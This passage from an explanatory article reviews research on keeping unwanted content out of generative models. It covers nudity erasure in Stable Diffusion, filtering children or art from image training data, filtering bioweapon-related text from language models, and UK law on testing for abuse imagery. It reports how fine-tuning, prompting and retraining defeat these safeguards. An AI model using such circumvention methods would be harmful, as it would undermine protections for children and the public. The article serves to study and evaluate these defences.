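target = ε(x, t) − η × [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

The term in brackets is what the concept adds to the prediction, and subtracting it trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction. η sets the strength of that shift. After 1,000 training steps on single images, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for version 2.0.

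Heng and Soh's table allows a comparison of several methods under the same conditions:

| Model | Exposed female breasts on I2P |
|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 295 |
| Version 2.1 (filtered data) | 154 |
| 1.4 with Heng and Soh's own method | 83 |
| 1.4 with safety guidance (medium) | 42 |
| 1.4 with Gandikota and colleagues' erasure | 26 |

These methods have side effects too. In the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, the mildest setting removed 83% of the nudity and made pictures of ordinary objects 7% less recognisable to a classifier. The strongest removed 92% of the nudity and made the pictures 34% less recognisable. Heng and Soh noticed that the model sometimes produced images unrelated to the prompt after erasure.

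Kumar and colleagues later got better results by training version 1.4 further with reinforcement learning. The model generated images for both harmless and sexual prompts, and a CLIP-style model scored how well each image matched its prompt. For sexual prompts, the researchers first shifted the prompt's embedding towards descriptions of safe content, so that a clothed picture scored higher than a nude. NudeNet detections on I2P fell by 95%, from 646 to 31, and the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The model also followed complex prompts better, and its score on a standard test of this rose from 42% to 48%.

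A variant with a harsher penalty reduced the detections to 15, but Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its images. The paper's abstract combines the best figure from each model, 15 and 18.07%, although no single model achieved both. On ordinary prompts, both models' images also resembled real photographs less closely than those of version 1.4, by a standard measure called FID. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images.

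## Does removing training data remove a capability?

The case for filtering is that a model cannot reproduce material that was not in its training data. Safety training applied to a finished model tends to hide an ability without erasing it, so anyone who can train the model further can often restore it. If filtering keeps the ability from forming, there is no hidden ability for further training to restore.

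Filtering can still fail in three ways. The filter may miss some images, as LAION's detector does, and the model may learn the concept from those. The model may combine concepts it learned separately, the way an image generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Or someone may restore the concept by training the finished model further. Either of the first two may explain why Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce nudity. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a different concept by training the same models with and without a filter.

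### A model trained without children

Stability AI had removed pornography from its training data to keep its model from combining it with children, whereas Creţu and colleagues removed images of children. Thorn, a child-protection charity, and the organisation All Tech Is Human recommend keeping children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. "Under 18" is also easier to define than "sexually explicit". The researchers could not legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they tested whether the filtered models could still produce a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

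They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including keyword searches in captions, age estimators and models that answer questions about pictures. The best method, which used both the picture and the caption, found 93.9% of the children in a hand-labelled sample from CC3M (Google Conceptual Captions), but it also flagged 35% of the pictures of people that showed no child. The best method that used only the picture found 87.9% of the children, and the best that used only the caption found 58.8%.

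If 7% of the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B showed children, as in CC3M, a filter this good would miss about 10 million of them.

The researchers then trained image generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture on CC3M and LAION-Face, a set of LAION images of human faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and one on the filtered images, with the same starting weights, image order and random noise. They used a pretrained text encoder, so the filter did not cover everything the models had learned from. Paid raters judged the results.

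| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Share of children detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Images of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Prompts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
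| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The number of prompts is the study's measure of difficulty. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The difficulty is the smallest n that makes at least one success sufficiently likely, which Creţu and colleagues set at 95%:

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability r, a user needs n attempts for at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. When r is 0.5, n is 5, and when r is 0.25, n is 11, so a filter that halves the success rate from 50% to 25% adds only six attempts. When r is small, n is roughly 3/r, and a filter would have to reduce the success rate to 1% before n reached 299.

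The filtered models were far from that. Needing 12 prompts implies a success rate of 22% to 24%, and needing 9 implies 28% to 31%. A second prompting strategy lowered the prompt counts from 12 and 9 to 9 and 7. A model generates a picture in seconds, so needing this many prompts is not much of an obstacle.

Filtering did make the people in the successful pictures look older. Raters thought they looked about 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. After adjusting for the quality and style of the pictures, the gap was at least six years with either prompting strategy. The prompt count doesn't reflect this change because it treats anyone who looks under 18 as a success. This may be because a model can approximate an older teenager from pictures of adults, but those pictures are less useful for approximating a small child.

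Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After fine-tuning on 1,000 images of children, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more prompts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. The adjusted age gap shrank to 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 for LAION-Face, although the paper's introduction puts it at two years. When the researchers adapted the models to depict a particular person, filtering made no significant difference.

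To test whether a perfect filter would have done better, the researchers used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data because it was released in November 2022, after the model had finished training. The model could not draw it from any prompt they tried. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped, but a scrambled version of the name worked almost as well (85 of 100).

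Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about open-weight models is slightly too strong, since some of the age gap survived fine-tuning. They also expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because the same detection rate leaves more images behind. The lower prompt count for LAION-Face fits this, but its filter also missed twice the share of children, so size may not be the only reason. For closed models, they leave open the possibility that a better detector could remove enough images to make prompting fail.

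### Damage to ordinary concepts

Filtering out images of children also affected how well a model could draw things that often appear beside them. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because every LAION-Face image contains a face and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's. The filtered CC3M model was not worse at drawing playgrounds. More than half of the CC3M images show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

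When prompted for "mother", both filtered models generated older-looking women. The filtered LAION-Face model also generated women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artistic styles. A standard measure of overall image quality captured almost none of this and changed significantly in only two of the comparisons.

The researchers repeated the experiment with detectors that raised fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, filtering no longer made mothers look older or women look more stylised in generated images. But on CC3M, the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate and mothers more stylised, which the first filter had not done. False alarms therefore explain only part of the damage. Removing pictures of children also removes the mothers and playgrounds in them, and a more accurate detector cannot avoid that.

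### Removing all people, or all paintings

A broader filter can work better against prompting. In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a version of their image generator GLIDE on data without any people. According to Creţu and colleagues, the GLIDE team could not get it to draw a person with any prompt. Training data without children still includes millions of adults, who have the same kinds of faces and bodies, but this model's data had nothing that similar to a person. Few people would want a general image generator that cannot draw people, though, and the result applies only to prompting, not fine-tuning.

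For *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model, first called "Art-Free" and later Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. Because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art, they used a text encoder trained only on text. In a manual check of 10,000 images, 71 still contained some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none contained a painting.

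The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a user study, participants preferred its imitations in 76% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was prompted with the artist's name. The researchers estimated that about a third of the images in Stable Diffusion's training data contained art.

The filter did make the model worse at imitating art without further training. Ren and colleagues also tried StyleAligned, which needs no training to copy the style of a reference picture. Its style score was 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 with the photograph-only model. However, the photograph-only model could learn to paint well from about 22 pictures per artist. They point out that this weakens the case for protecting artists by leaving their work out of training data.

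### Language models

Filtering has worked much better in some language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

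To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that is related to the dangerous kind. Because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model sees and scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

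The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

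O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run more. They think getting suitable text would be harder, since the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant passage.

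Dropping a whole document also loses any harmless text it contains. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, and found a better trade-off between losing the unwanted ability and keeping the rest. The method worked with imperfect labels, withstood hostile fine-tuning, and became more effective as models grew, though the largest they studied had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The finding about model size is compatible with Creţu and colleagues' expectation about large datasets, because the concern about images is how many examples a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford still advise against relying on filtering alone, and found that training a model to refuse requests can add to its effect.

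Results for toxic language are less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 papers, one by Maini and colleagues and the other, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li and colleagues. Both found that models trained on cleaned data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen the toxic text. Their explanation is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid it. Schramowski and colleagues made a similar argument for safety guidance in image models. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

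Much less is known about commercial models. By August 2025 several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Why specialist knowledge may be easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what a model needs to show the behaviour. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on it usually can't infer it from the rest. Toxicity requires no precise knowledge, since a model can produce rude text using words it learned from harmless documents. Removing the worst examples therefore leaves most of what the model needs.

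Their argument is about text, but it also fits the image results. Children have faces, limbs and clothes, as do the adults who remain in the data. A painting has colours, shapes and subjects that also appear in photographs. A model trained on the remaining data needs only a few examples to learn how to combine these parts, which may be why 1,000 images were enough for children and about 22 for a painter's style. Specialist biology, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach the model the others.

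This is still a hypothesis. The experiments used different kinds of models and measured different things, so 1,000 images and 300 million tokens are not comparable. Nobody has run an experiment that removes both kinds of content from the same model. If the hypothesis is right, nudity is probably one of the harder cases, because skin and bodies appear in many harmless pictures.

Biological models would be another useful test. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

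### What the law lets testers do

Creţu and colleagues could not check whether glasses were a good substitute, because generating child sexual abuse material is illegal where they work, even for research. Their pictures all contain faces, and many show no body, so the results may overstate or understate how well the filter would work against real abuse images.

Companies also have trouble testing whether a model can produce such material. Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that British law either blocked these tests or exposed companies to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

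The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this by letting the government create, by regulation, a legal defence for authorised testers. This power came into force on 29 June 2026 and covers tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government can attach conditions and charge fees. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

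The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence did not come into force with the testing power. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. It would therefore apply to the kind of retraining that a data filter cannot prevent.

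The testing power gives testers no new defence until the government makes the regulations and approves the testers, individually or as organisations. A British defence also would not protect researchers from prosecution under the laws of Switzerland, Germany or the United States, where Creţu and most of her colleagues work.
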